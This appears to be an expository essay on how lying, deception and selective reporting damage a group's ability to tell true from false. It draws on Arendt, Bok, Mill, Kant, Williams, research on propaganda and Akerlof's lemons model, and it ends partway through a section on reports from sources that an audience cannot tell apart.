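# How dishonesty damages a group's ability to tell true from false

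## How groups learn from what people say, and what counts as dishonesty

Dishonesty means lying or otherwise misleading people on purpose. Most discussion of it concerns the liar and the person who believes the lie. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have also asked how it affects everyone else, and in particular whether a group that hears many lies gets worse at telling true from false. The question arises because people learn most of what they know from one another.

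A parent who buys paracetamol syrup for a child with a fever believes that the bottle holds paracetamol, that paracetamol brings down fevers, that one spoonful is safe at the child's age, and that the syrup will not react with the antibiotic the child is already taking. The parent has checked none of this, and can tell little more than that the seal is unbroken and the syrup is sweet. For the rest, the parent relies on the manufacturer, the pharmacist, the researchers who ran the trials and the officials who read the results.

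### Testimony, and why nobody can check much of it

Philosophers call this kind of learning testimony, a term that covers anything a person learns from another's word, including news, records and recordings. The information often passes through several people. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* separates experts, who produce knowledge, from the "knowledge intermediaries" who carry it to citizens. The pharmacist and whoever wrote the leaflet in the box are both intermediaries. The parent needs all of these people to be honest and competent, but will never meet most of them.

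Experts also rely on what other people tell them. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, points out that a scientist accepts most theories, and almost all data, on that basis. Even in her own experiments she trusts the labels on the chemicals, and so does the chemist who tests the syrup.

In *Epistemic dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his irregular heartbeat was a premature ventricular contraction, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He thought the list was virtually endless. He could perhaps have collected the evidence for some of these beliefs. But *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) summarises his argument that the world is too large, and one person's time and intellect too limited, for anyone to collect much of the evidence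 for what they believe.

Checking also tends to rely on more testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes this problem, which the philosopher Tony Coady emphasized. Someone who wants to know whether Alice is truthful may ask Bill. To check Bill she asks Carly, and to check Carly she has to go back to Alice or find a fourth person. A parent who doubts the label can send the syrup to a laboratory, but must then trust the laboratory's report.

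A group that cannot check everything needs some rule for deciding whom to believe. Members of the Royal Society in seventeenth-century England routinely took each other's word, although their motto was *Nullius in verba*, "on no man's word". According to the historian Steven Shapin, whose book Lipton reviews, their rule was broadly to believe gentlemen, because they supposed that a gentleman had no motive to lie and was bound by honour to tell the truth.

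Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. Reductionists, in the tradition of David Hume, require positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, for thinking the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists, in the tradition of Thomas Reid, hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have some reason to doubt it. Most philosophers on both sides accept that testimony is an important source of knowledge (Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*), but they differ over how and when it works. Dishonesty is a problem on both accounts. Lies spoil the record of reliability that reductionists want hearers to rely on, and news of frequent lying may itself be a reason for doubt, even about speakers who have never lied.

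Researchers often measure lying by having participants roll a die in private under a paper cup and earn more money for reporting a higher number. If everyone lied as much as they could, everyone would report a six, but not everyone does. *The science of honesty* (Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) concludes from fifteen years of research that people are fairly honest, though not always, and that many refuse to tell a single lie even for €150. It also warns that most of this evidence concerns people who act alone and can't be caught. Companies rarely decide what to print on a bottle under those conditions. In one study where people had to lie together, about a fifth of the 2,716 participants lied as much as they could.

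### Lies, deception, bullshit and honest error

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that others will believe it. A manufacturer who labels a syrup paracetamol, knowing that it is coloured sugar water, is lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a similar traditional definition. Under this definition, a lie can turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing him to be somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him. The prisoner lied, but he deceived nobody about the hiding place. A statement can also be a lie even if the hearer sees through it.

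Philosophers still disagree about borderline cases of lying. Suppose a student tells the dean "I did not cheat" when both of them know that she did. On the traditional definition she is not lying, because she has no hope that the dean will believe her. The philosopher Andreas Stokke holds that she is lying, because she asserts something she believes is false and proposes that they both accept it for the purposes of the conversation.

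Deception means causing a false belief on purpose. People can do this by lying, but also by making true but misleading statements, selecting facts or staging a scene. Unlike lying, deception requires that someone end up with a false belief. Deception can also happen without words. A seller who dresses shop assistants in white coats so that customers will think they are pharmacists deceives every customer who believes it.

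People can deceive others with true statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before. Philosophers call such an answer a palter. If it works, her boyfriend believes she has not seen Valentino this week, as he would have if she had lied and said no.

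Selective reporting can mislead people on a larger scale. Suppose a company runs twenty trials of a useless medicine, and each has a one in twenty chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one trial shows a benefit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the company publishes a lucky trial and withholds the rest, every sentence it publishes can be true, yet doctors may believe the same thing as if it had invented the result. In one respect this is worse than a lie, because a reader who checks each published sentence will find nothing wrong.

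It is harder to decide whether silence alone is dishonest. Some philosophers argue that hiding a fact leaves others ignorant rather than mistaken. The company's silence about its unpublished trials does more than leave others ignorant, because it makes the published trial misleading.

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines bullshit as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. A celebrity who recommends a syrup for a fee, without ever wondering whether it works, is bullshitting. Frankfurt argues that a liar must think he knows the truth, since he has to steer people away from it. The bullshitter needs no view of the facts and may be right by accident, but he conceals his lack of interest in getting things right. Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever people have to speak about things they do not understand, as they often do in public life.

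He also called bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies, arguing that someone who talks this way for long enough can lose the habit of attending to how things are. He offers no data for this conjecture about the speaker's mind, and it leaves open how bullshit affects listeners.

An honest error is a false statement by someone who believes it. A pharmacist who misreads a decimal point and recommends ten times the right dose has not lied, though the mistake may harm a child much more than a fraudulent manufacturer's sugar water would. The harm in a single case is therefore a poor guide to how dishonest anyone was. The difference is more likely to show afterwards, because the pharmacist will want to hear about the mistake, while the manufacturer has every reason to hide the fraud.

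### Believing falsehoods and disbelieving truths

A group can go wrong by believing something false, such as that sugar water cures a fever, or by disbelieving something true. A parent who has heard about fake medicines might distrust a real one and leave a child's fever untreated.

Two measures distinguish these errors. Discernment is the gap between how much people believe true claims and how much they believe false ones. General distrust is lower belief in true and false claims alike. The hypothetical figures below show how a group might judge 100 true claims and 100 false ones at the start and after each of two different changes.

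| | True, believed | True, disbelieved | False, believed | False, disbelieved | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| With more general distrust | 60 | 40 | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| With less discernment | 65 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 20 |

With more general distrust, the group believes far fewer falsehoods but also twenty fewer true claims, and the gap between the two is unchanged. Counting only the falsehoods would make this look like a success. With less discernment, the group still believes 110 of the 200 claims, but more of them are false.

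How much harm general distrust does depends on what the group hears. If 950 of every 1,000 claims are true, the same rise in distrust leads the group to reject 190 more true claims and 10 more false ones. That seems to leave the group much worse off, unless believing one of those 10 false claims would have done serious harm, as a false claim about a lethal dose could.

Psychologists use signal detection theory, a method that grew out of research on perception, to measure people's ability to tell true from false separately from the threshold a claim has to pass before they accept it. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, report that each can change without the other. They add a third factor, a lower threshold for claims that suit one's own side. In a study of American Democrats and Republicans, participants were quite accurate when they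 judged whether political claims were true. When they decided what to share, they did no better than chance at separating true claims from false ones, even though they were much more reluctant to share claims than to believe them.

The distinction can change whether a remedy seems to work. Gawronski and colleagues cite a reanalysis of games that train people to resist misinformation. Players accepted fewer false claims afterwards, but apparently because they had grown warier of claims in general. The reanalysis found no improvement in their ability to tell true from false.

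Discernment is harder to measure than the table suggests. In *Spotting False News and Doubting True News*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) use the same kind of gap as the table, subtracting the average accuracy rating of false news from that of true news. They measure excess scepticism separately, by comparing how far people underrate true news with how far they overrate false news. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* argues that the simple gap also depends on how strict people are in their ratings, so researchers can mistake a change in strictness for a change in discernment.

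Signal detection theory avoids this problem by measuring ability separately from strictness. If H is the share of true claims that people believe and F the share of false ones, then ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. Strictness is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. The group in the table starts with a d′ of about 1.37. If its ability stayed the same but it became strict enough to believe only 10 of the false claims, it would believe about 53 of the true ones. The simple gap would shrink from 50 to 43, so a researcher might wrongly report a loss of discernment.

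### How a lie can harm people who never heard it

A group's information environment consists of the sources, records, habits and institutions that its members use to learn what is true. For the parent, it includes the label, the pharmacist, the regulator's files, the neighbours' advice, and the habit of reading the leaflet before opening the bottle.

Two terms from economics help to describe damage to a group's ability to tell true from false. A commons is a resource that many people use and that each can damage with little harm to themselves. The usual example is a shared pasture, where a herder who adds a cow gets all of its milk while everyone's animals have less grass. An externality is a harm that falls on people other than the person who causes it, as when factory smoke dirties the neighbours' washing.

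Suppose the seller of sugar water makes £5 on each bottle, and when the fraud comes out, people in the town stop trusting medicine labels in general. Honest makers lose sales, and some children go without a drug that works. None of this reduces the seller's £5, so a seller who cares only about profit will ignore it. This harm would be an externality, and trust in labels would be a commons. But this argument holds only if customers blame labels in general. If they blame only that seller, honest makers lose nothing and labels stay as useful as before.

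The main views of the harm from dishonesty differ on four questions. Two are whether distrust does spread from deceivers to honest sources and how few deceivers it takes to mislead a group. Artificial intelligence has made the other two more pressing. They are whether systems that can produce arguments on request give falsehood an advantage over truth, and whether people who check claims can keep up when falsehoods take almost no effort to make.

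## The view that constant lying destroys the capacity to judge

Hannah Arendt, a German-born political theorist, thought that constant lying by a government harms even the people who see through it. She argued that the government may never convince people of its lies for long, but it can leave them unable to judge what is true. *Truth and Politics* (Arendt, 1967) sets out this argument. She wrote it after a dispute over *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, her book about the trial of a Nazi official, in which she thought her critics had told an amazing number of lies about what she had written.

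### Why facts are easy to lie about

If someone burned every geometry book, people could work out again that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but they could not deduce that Leon Trotsky helped lead the Russian Revolution. Soviet history books left him out, and if every other record had vanished too, probably nobody would have recovered the fact.

Arendt's explanation is that facts could always have been otherwise. German troops invaded Belgium in August 1914, but logic did not require them to. Georges Clemenceau, France's wartime prime minister, reportedly said he did not know whom historians would blame for the war, but was certain they would not say that Belgium had invaded Germany. Arendt was less certain, because she thought that removing the invasion from the record would take a monopoly of power over the whole civilised world, and that such a monopoly was not hard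 to imagine.

Facts are not self-evident, so people have to establish them through eyewitnesses, who are often unreliable, and documents, which may be forgeries. When witnesses disagree, people can only call more witnesses, which is the regress Coady described for testimony in general.

A liar can exploit this weakness by fitting a story to what the audience hopes or expects to hear. Real events often surprise people, so the lie may well sound more logical than the truth. This explains how a single lie can succeed. To explain how lying could damage judgement itself, Arendt turned to the history of political lies.

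### The old political lie and the modern one

Diplomats and statesmen used to lie mainly about secrets and intentions. They lied about particular matters to deceive an enemy, and they still knew the truth among themselves. Arendt compared such a lie to a hole torn in a fabric. A minister who denies a secret treaty leaves the other evidence intact, including the letters, the troop movements and the other government's archives. Historians can find the lie because it does not fit that evidence.

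Arendt worried about modern lies that deny things practically everyone knows. Her examples included leaders of democracies. Charles de Gaulle based French policy on the claim that France was one of the victors of the Second World War, and the West German chancellor Konrad Adenauer maintained that Nazi barbarism had affected only a small part of his country.

A lie about a well-known fact forces the liar to change everything connected with it. Arendt cites a Soviet memorandum of 1935 whose writer asked what to do with the congress speeches of disgraced Bolshevik leaders and with anthologies that some of them had edited with Lenin. The writer also asked whether to confiscate a whole journal issue if it contained an article by Trotsky. If officials managed to change every such record, historians would have no inconsistencies left to find.

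People who tell the modern kind of lie also tend to come to believe it. Arendt illustrates this with a medieval story about a sentry who sounded the alarm as a joke. The whole town rushed to the walls, and the last to rush there was the sentry. She concludes that it is hard to hold on to a truth that nobody else shares. A cold-blooded liar still knows the truth, so it survives in at least one person. Once liars believe their own story, they and their followers protect it together, and may come to see anyone in the group who mentions the facts as more dangerous than the enemy.

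One of Arendt's later examples does not quite fit this pattern, because the officials in it could tell true from false and still judged badly. The Pentagon Papers were a secret official history of American decisions on Vietnam. Arendt remarked in an interview that very few of the intellectuals who wrote them believed in the "domino theory", the idea that if one country fell to communism its neighbours would follow. Intelligence reports contradicted the theory every morning, but these officials went on acting on it because they had no other framework.

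### From changing lies to cynicism

A government that lies about everything has to keep changing its lies as circumstances change. It issues new history books, replaces pages in encyclopedias, and replaces some names with others. People who live through this can see that official statements are unreliable, but they can't work out what is true from that alone.

Arendt made this point with a remark by the sixteenth-century French essayist Michel de Montaigne. In her version, if falsehood had only one face, as truth does, people could be certain that the opposite of whatever a liar said was true, but the reverse of truth has a thousand shapes. Suppose a known liar says that a missing man is in Leipzig. If the man could only be in Leipzig or Dresden, listeners can conclude that he is in Dresden. If he could be in any of a thousand towns, they can rule out only Leipzig.

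Montaigne also thought that liars who keep altering a true story struggle to avoid being caught, because the truth entered their memory first and tends to push out the invented version. Arendt agreed that people who keep changing their stories cannot stick to any of them. But people who catch a liar may still not know what is true.

Hannah Arendt concluded that the surest long-term result of constant lying is a kind of cynicism, a refusal to believe anything, however well established. People lose "the sense by which we take our bearings in the real world" rather than coming to accept the lies as truth. She saw no remedy for this loss.

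In October 1973 Arendt gave a shorter version to the French writer Roger Errera, in an interview for French television. She told him that once a country no longer has a free press, and everybody always lies to you, nobody believes anything any longer. She said that such a people cannot make up its mind and loses its capacity to act, and also to think and judge, so a ruler can do as he pleases with it.

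In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Arendt instead described a mixture of cynicism and gullibility, in which the masses would "believe everything and nothing". Their leaders could get them to believe a fantastic statement one day. If shown proof the next day that it was false, the same people would insist they had known all along it was a lie, and admire the leaders for their cleverness.

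These two accounts predict different errors. The interview describes general distrust, while the 1951 book describes a loss of discernment, in which people accept a fantastic statement and then shrug off proof that it is false. The book also puts the cynicism before the propaganda, which took advantage of mass audiences who already "held every statement to be a lie anyhow". In the later works, constant lying produces the cynicism.

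### An altered quotation

A neater version of what Arendt told Errera has circulated on social media under her name. In *On Fake Hannah Arendt Quotations*, Berkowitz (2024) called it fake and identified the interview as its closest source. He supposed that whoever changed it wanted something simpler than her long sentences.

Berkowitz thought the alteration mattered even if it was only stylistic. He had argued the same about the documentary *Vita Activa*, which showed more than 30 quotations from Arendt, nearly all of them altered. He warned that when people silently rewrite a thinker's words, readers may start to feel that the actual words are optional. That would be a small example of the blurring between fact and lie that Arendt feared.

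Here the rewriting also changes the argument. In the altered version, constant lying is "aimed" at ensuring that no one believes anything any more. In the interview, Arendt called disbelief a consequence and did not mention an aim. The altered version adds that people who cannot tell truth from lies cannot tell right from wrong, which she did not tell Errera. Evidence about what rulers intend would bear on the altered claim, but testing what she actually said requires evidence about what happens to the people who hear the lies.

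### Four claims that can come apart

Arendt's argument combines four claims about those people:

- They stop believing the liar.
- They stop believing everyone else as well.
- They lose the distinction between true and false.
- They become passive.

If a ministry invents harvest figures every year, a farmer who stops believing it and asks travellers about other districts has become a better judge of the harvest. If he distrusts the travellers too, he will miss some truths, but he may still find their reports more credible than the ministry's. He loses the capacity to judge only if he can no longer tell good reports from bad ones, or no longer thinks that the size of the harvest is a matter of fact. He may also keep quiet at the village meeting for reasons unrelated to his judgment, such as fear of the police.

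Arendt's most direct evidence comes from several months she spent in Germany after the war. *The Aftermath of Nazi Rule* (Arendt, 1950) describes people who treated facts as if they were opinions. An otherwise normally intelligent woman in southern Germany told Arendt that the Russians had begun the war by attacking Danzig, a city that Germany attacked in 1939. Others gave a surprising variety of answers about who began the war, and nobody much minded, because people assumed everyone had a right to an opinion. Arendt thought the average German took this for democracy. She blamed Nazi propaganda, which had accustomed people to a world where a thing could be true today and false tomorrow.

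These observations support the claim that people lost the distinction between true and false, in the sense that they stopped treating questions of fact as having answers. They are much weaker evidence that lying was the cause. Arendt had no comparable observations from before 1933, and people whose country had started and lost a terrible war had other reasons to be vague about who began it. *America and the Emerging Europe* (1995) adds that Arendt did not recognise that the bombing of Hamburg and Dresden, the rapes by Soviet soldiers and the forced resettlement of millions were more immediate to Germans than what the Nazis' victims had suffered. In her 1967 essay, Arendt also reported that people in free countries turned unwelcome facts into matters of opinion too. If so, the habit does not require a government that lies about everything.

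Berlin is also an awkward case for Arendt, because exposure to Nazi lies had not been enough to destroy its people's judgement. They had lived under the same regime, yet she found them remarkably well informed. They still hated Hitler and spoke frankly about what had happened to the city's Jews. Arendt admitted that she did not know why they were different.

Arendt's evidence that people stop believing the liar is mixed, because *The Origins of Totalitarianism* includes a case in which disbelief did the liar no harm. When Hitler swore before the Weimar Republic's supreme court that he would respect the law, Nazi party members knew that he was lying. She writes that these members, who were far from passive, trusted him more than ever because he had apparently fooled the authorities.

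The same book suggests that many people did believe official lies. Arendt wrote that Red Army soldiers suffered a "tremendous shock of disillusion" when they reached Europe and saw how people lived there. They would hardly have been shocked if they had disbelieved everything they had heard about life abroad. She thought only the elite formations had really lost the ability to tell fact from fiction, and that this took careful training. Elite members who had been told that only Moscow had a subway would not be unduly surprised to find one in Paris, but ordinary party members still wanted proofs. She also distinguished the leaders' tactical lies, which changed from day to day, from a central fiction, such as a Jewish world conspiracy, that stayed fixed and that members believed fervently. Her argument about changing lies applies only to the tactical ones.

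Arendt offers the least support for the claim that people stop believing everyone. She wrote that people under totalitarian rule commonly feel everything they rely on wobble, but she gave no cases of someone coming to distrust a friend or a doctor because they had learned to distrust the government. Researchers have since tested in experiments whether distrust spreads this way.

Her report from Germany gives mixed evidence of passivity. She saw a stubborn unwillingness to use whatever initiative the occupation allowed. But she also saw people working longer and harder than anywhere else, which she interpreted as a way to avoid thinking about reality. In the Soviet zone, where people lived under another police regime, she found that a strong comradeship had grown up and that almost everyone detested the regime, so they had evidently made up their minds about it.

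### What Arendt conceded

Arendt did not think that liars win in the end. She wrote that facts are fragile but also stubborn, and that those in power can destroy a truth but cannot replace it with anything as stable. Propaganda images don't last long, because no government controls the whole world and fragments of fact keep disturbing them. In "Lying in Politics" (The New York Review of Books, 1971), she went further, arguing that a liar may get away with any number of single falsehoods but not with lying on principle. Totalitarian attempts to rewrite the past had terrible results, but they did not produce lasting deception.

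This fits her theory, because people become cynical when lies keep collapsing. If the lies lasted, people would simply believe them. Her concession about institutions is harder to reconcile with the theory. Courts and universities, she wrote, hold truthfulness as their highest standard, and their mere existence greatly improves the chances that truth will prevail in public. Historians and journalists matter for the same reason. She noted that these institutions depend on the government's goodwill, but where they survive, people who have stopped believing the government can turn to them instead.

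The Pentagon Papers recorded false body counts and doctored damage reports, but Arendt pointed out that these lies were known before *The New York Times* published the papers, according to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Lying and Politics* (2011). Americans who distrusted the army's figures could read reporters who had checked them. Her argument that constant lying destroys the capacity to judge is therefore most plausible for countries where the state controls the courts, the universities and the press, and much less plausible for a free country with a dishonest government.

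### What propaganda does in authoritarian states

Researchers have since studied state propaganda in the kind of country where Arendt's argument should be most likely to hold. In *Propaganda as Signaling*, Haifeng Huang (2015) asks why governments keep paying for propaganda that citizens often recognise and even mock. He argues that a government can use it to display its strength.

For example, suppose a strong government needs 2 units of effort to fill every school and television channel with one message, and a weak one needs 8 because it has trouble making teachers and editors obey. Suppose scaring off protesters is worth 5 units of effort to either. The strong government gains 3 by spreading the message and the weak one would lose 3, so only the strong one does it. Citizens who see the message everywhere can therefore infer that the government is strong, even if they do not believe it.

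Huang tested the theory with survey data from China. People who knew the official messages better were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it had a strong capacity to keep order and less willing to take part in dissent. This is a correlation, and people who learn official messages well may differ from others in ways that also make them cautious. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang reported experimental evidence that crude propaganda worsened Chinese citizens' opinion of the regime but also made them less willing to protest.

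If Huang is right, a ruler can produce the passivity that Arendt described without damaging anyone's judgement. The citizens in his theory reason well. They see that the message is propaganda, infer that the government is powerful, and therefore remain passive.

Lisa Wedeen reached a related conclusion about Syria in *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999). Official publications praised President Hafez al-Assad in absurd terms, once calling him the country's leading pharmacist. Few Syrians believed these claims, but they acted in public as if they did, and so showed one another that everyone obeyed. In private they joked about the claims, which they could only do because they knew the claims were false.

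Other research finds that propaganda does persuade. China introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools province by province between 2004 and 2010, so Davide Cantoni, Yuyu Chen and colleagues could compare students who had used the old and new books. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), they surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had studied the new curriculum thought better of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets, as the authorities had intended. Textbooks can persuade without lying, so this is evidence about official persuasion in general.

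In 1950, Arendt found surprisingly few traces of lasting Nazi indoctrination in Germany. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth tested something very close to this in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), using surveys from 1996 and 2006. Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were much more anti-Semitic than those born earlier or later, and many still believed the regime's central lie half a century after it fell. Schooling seemed to have had more effect than radio or film, particularly where prejudice was already common. Arendt may have missed these beliefs because few Germans would have admitted them to a Jewish visitor in 1950.

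A 2016 account from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, seems closer to Arendt's. *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, by Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews, describes Russian propaganda as high in volume, fast, repetitive, and committed neither to the truth nor to consistency. The lies change, as they do in Arendt's theory. After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, for instance, Russian outlets offered a series of different explanations.

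But Paul and Matthews mostly explained why such propaganda might persuade people. Psychologists have found that repetition makes a claim feel familiar, that people give weight to a claim they hear from several sources, and that first impressions are hard to dislodge. Paul and Matthews applied these findings to Russia but did not measure what happened to Russian audiences. They make a good case that propagandists can contradict themselves and still be effective, but they cannot show whether listeners end up convinced, confused or cynical.

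Arendt's statement that there is no remedy can also be tested. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone made almost no difference, because the students did not seek out politically sensitive news. That looks like the apathy Arendt described. But when the researchers also gave some students a temporary incentive to read foreign news, those students kept reading it after the incentive ended, and their knowledge and opinions changed substantially. They could still learn from better sources despite their earlier lack of interest. However, censorship is milder than the constantly changing lies Arendt had in mind, and students at Beijing universities may recover more easily than most people.

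## The view that trust is a shared resource which lies use up

Arendt's argument was about governments that lie about everything. Sissela Bok, a Swedish-born philosopher, thought that small lies by ordinary people could also damage trust, which everyone relies on. In *Lying* (1978), she compared trust to a natural resource. Time magazine opened an article on duplicity in American life with her claim that people should protect trust just as much as the air they breathe or the water they drink. A lie's damage to this shared trust is an externality, so a purely selfish liar would ignore it.

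Even people who reason well may learn less if they cannot tell which sources deserve belief, or if honest sources give up.

### Bok's presumption against lying

Bok asked readers to imagine a world where people did not usually tell the truth. As Fullinwider explains in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, nobody there could rely on anything they heard or read. They would have to find out even simple things for themselves, and they could hardly learn how, because schooling requires trusting textbooks.

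Liars need other people to be honest, because a lie works only if someone believes it. In economics, a free rider is someone who enjoys a benefit while leaving others to provide it, and Bok thought that most liars were free riders on other people's truthfulness. She argued that, in fairness, people who want others to tell the truth, and who don't think they are more special than others, ought to be truthful too.

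This view is the basis of Bok's principle of veracity, a strong presumption against lying. A good enough reason can override the presumption, but the would-be liar must first look for truthful alternatives and consider what the lie might do to the general practice of truth-telling. She must also be able to defend the lie to reasonable people, including people unlike herself. Bok wanted this outside check because people planning a lie easily convince themselves that it is for a good cause, while people who have been lied to almost never agree.

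One of her examples was a recruiter who invented unflattering rumours about job candidates to see how their referees would react. The recruiter was proud of the method, which got her fuller references, but she had not considered that a boss might deny a rumour, still have doubts about the candidate, and promote somebody else.

Bok also worried that small lies grow into practices. A 1978 review of her book in The New York Review of Books discussed her account of doctors who give patients sugar pills without telling them. The deception can spread from treatment to diagnosis and then to experiments, and doctors can justify each step with the same excuses. The reviewer added that once patients know doctors lie about their condition, they will not believe a doctor who truthfully says a tumour is benign.

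Bok's imaginary world shows how much truth-telling is worth as a whole, but not how much harm one lie does. People can't live without air, yet one bonfire makes little difference to it. In a passage from *Common Values* (1995), reprinted in The Dish's *Quote For The Day* (2010), Bok answered that damage to trust, like damage to the atmosphere, is cumulative and hard to reverse. Suppose a lie earns the liar £5 and costs each of 100,000 other people a hundredth of a penny. None of them would notice, but together they would lose £10.

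This calculation assumes that the lie harms other people, which is a question of fact. The argument from fairness doesn't need that assumption, since a passenger who never pays the fare treats the other passengers unfairly even if the bus runs just as well. Someone could therefore accept Bok's principle and still doubt that lies do much damage to trust.

### Mill on trustworthiness and Kant on humanity

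The idea that a lie damages a shared good is older than Bok and appears in John Stuart Mill's *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill wrote that any departure from the truth, even an unintentional one, helps weaken "the trustworthiness of human assertion", which he considered the main support of social well-being. He concluded that someone who lies for convenience acts like one of mankind's worst enemies.

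A lie can reduce trust without reducing trustworthiness, or the reverse. Suppose 95 of every 100 medicine labels are accurate, and a new fraud reduces that to 94. If nobody finds out, people trust labels as much as before, but the labels deserve it slightly less. If the fraud is discovered and the authorities remove the fraudulent bottles, the labels are as accurate as before, but people may trust them less. Bok's view that lies use up trust therefore fits the lies that people discover, while undiscovered lies leave people with more trust than the facts justify.

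Mill allowed exceptions, mainly for withholding information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill. The lie had to save a person from great and undeserved harm, and there had to be no way of withholding the fact without a denial. He wanted people to recognise these exceptions and define their limits, so that the exceptions would weaken reliance on other people's word as little as possible. But a recognised exception would still weaken some people's trust, as the doctors in Bok's book show. If everyone knows that doctors may lie to the dangerously ill, healthy people can still believe their doctors, but a seriously ill patient has a reason to doubt any good news.

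Immanuel Kant allowed no exceptions to the duty to tell the truth. The French writer Benjamin Constant had objected that an absolute duty would require people to tell a murderer where his intended victim was hiding. In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), Kant accepted that it would, if the person could not avoid answering. He argued that a lie always injures someone, if not an individual then mankind generally, because the liar does what he can to make "declarations in general find no credit". Because contracts depend on declarations, he thought that a lie also undermined contractual rights.

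Although this sounds like Mill's argument, Helga Varden, in *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*, interprets it using Kant's distinction between material and formal wrongs. A material wrong violates a particular person's rights. A formal wrong violates nobody's rights in particular but is inconsistent with a world where people's rights are secure. Lying to the murderer is a formal wrong but not a material one, because he has no right to the information.

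Suppose the lie sends the murderer away and nobody learns of it. Mill would probably see a life saved with almost no damage to trust. On Varden's reading, Kant would still find the same formal wrong, because that wrong doesn't depend on anyone losing trust. Evidence that trust survives a great deal of lying would count against Mill's claim about consequences but would not affect Kant's claim.

### Why each person may gain by lying

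The English philosopher Bernard Williams examined the free-rider problem in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He imagined a small, simple society whose members see different things because they are in different places. Someone up a tree can see a herd that the people below cannot. They all do better if they pool what they know, which requires two virtues that Williams called Accuracy and Sincerity. Accuracy means taking care to get things right, which helps the person who has it. Sincerity means saying what you believe, which mostly helps other people.

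Suppose each of ten foragers finds one patch of fruit. An honest report is worth 1 to each of the other nine. A finder who sends the others the wrong way keeps an extra 2 for himself. If all ten are honest, each gains 9 from the others' reports. If only one lies, he gets 11. If all ten lie, each gets 2. Everyone is much better off when all are honest than when all lie, but each forager can gain 2 more by lying, whatever the others do.

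According to Levine's *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities*, Williams held that a society's need for something does not give an individual a good enough reason to supply it. He also rejected Kant's conclusion that lying is always wrong, arguing that if society depends on a general expectation of truthfulness, it follows only that most people should be truthful most of the time. Williams thought people could overcome the free-rider problem if they valued sincerity for its own sake, not just for its benefits to them.

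### Akerlof's market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how far the damage could go if sellers did not value honesty at all. An owner who has driven a car for a while knows how good it is, but a buyer cannot tell whether it is a "lemon", a bad car.

Suppose that car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that owners value a car at its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times that. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. But an owner will not sell for less than the car is worth to him, so when the price falls, the owners of the best cars stop selling. The table shows what happens if the price starts at 2 and falls to whatever buyers are willing to pay.

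| Price | Best car still on offer | Average quality on offer | Most that buyers will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

At any price p up to 2, owners offer only cars of quality p or lower. Their average quality is p/2, which is worth 3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4 to a buyer. That is always less than p, so buyers won't pay the price and nobody sells a car.

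The average car has a quality of 1 and would be worth 1.5 to a buyer, so the failure to trade wastes half a unit per car. Akerlof counts this loss as a harm caused by dishonesty. Cheated customers lose money, but dishonest sellers also drive out honest business that would have benefited both sides. In the model, all of the harm is of this second kind, because buyers refuse every offer and so nobody cheats them.

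Ignorance alone would not have this effect. If owners knew no more than buyers, everyone would expect any given car to have a quality of 1. Owners would accept anything above 1 and buyers would pay up to 1.5, so they could trade. The market fails because owners know the quality of their cars but cannot get buyers to believe what they say about it.

In real markets people often keep buying and spend time protecting themselves. Akerlof mentions Indian housewives who had to search their rice for stones of the same colour and shape, which sellers had deliberately added.

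### When an audience cannot tell sources apart

The same arithmetic can apply to information. Suppose investigators test medicines and sell their reports. The work behind a report costs between £0, for an invented one, and £2, with costs spread evenly across that range. Each report is worth one and a half times its cost to the customer. If customers cannot tell careful reports from invented ones, they will pay according to the average value. The most careful investigators cannot cover their costs, so they stop first, which lowers the average and drives out the next most careful.

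The customers cannot tell reliable reports from unreliable ones, so they distrust them all equally. This is general distrust in the sense used earlier. Arendt feared that lies would ruin people's judgement, but these customers judge correctly throughout. The group ends up knowing less about medicines because the investigators who did the work have left and no reliable reports remain.

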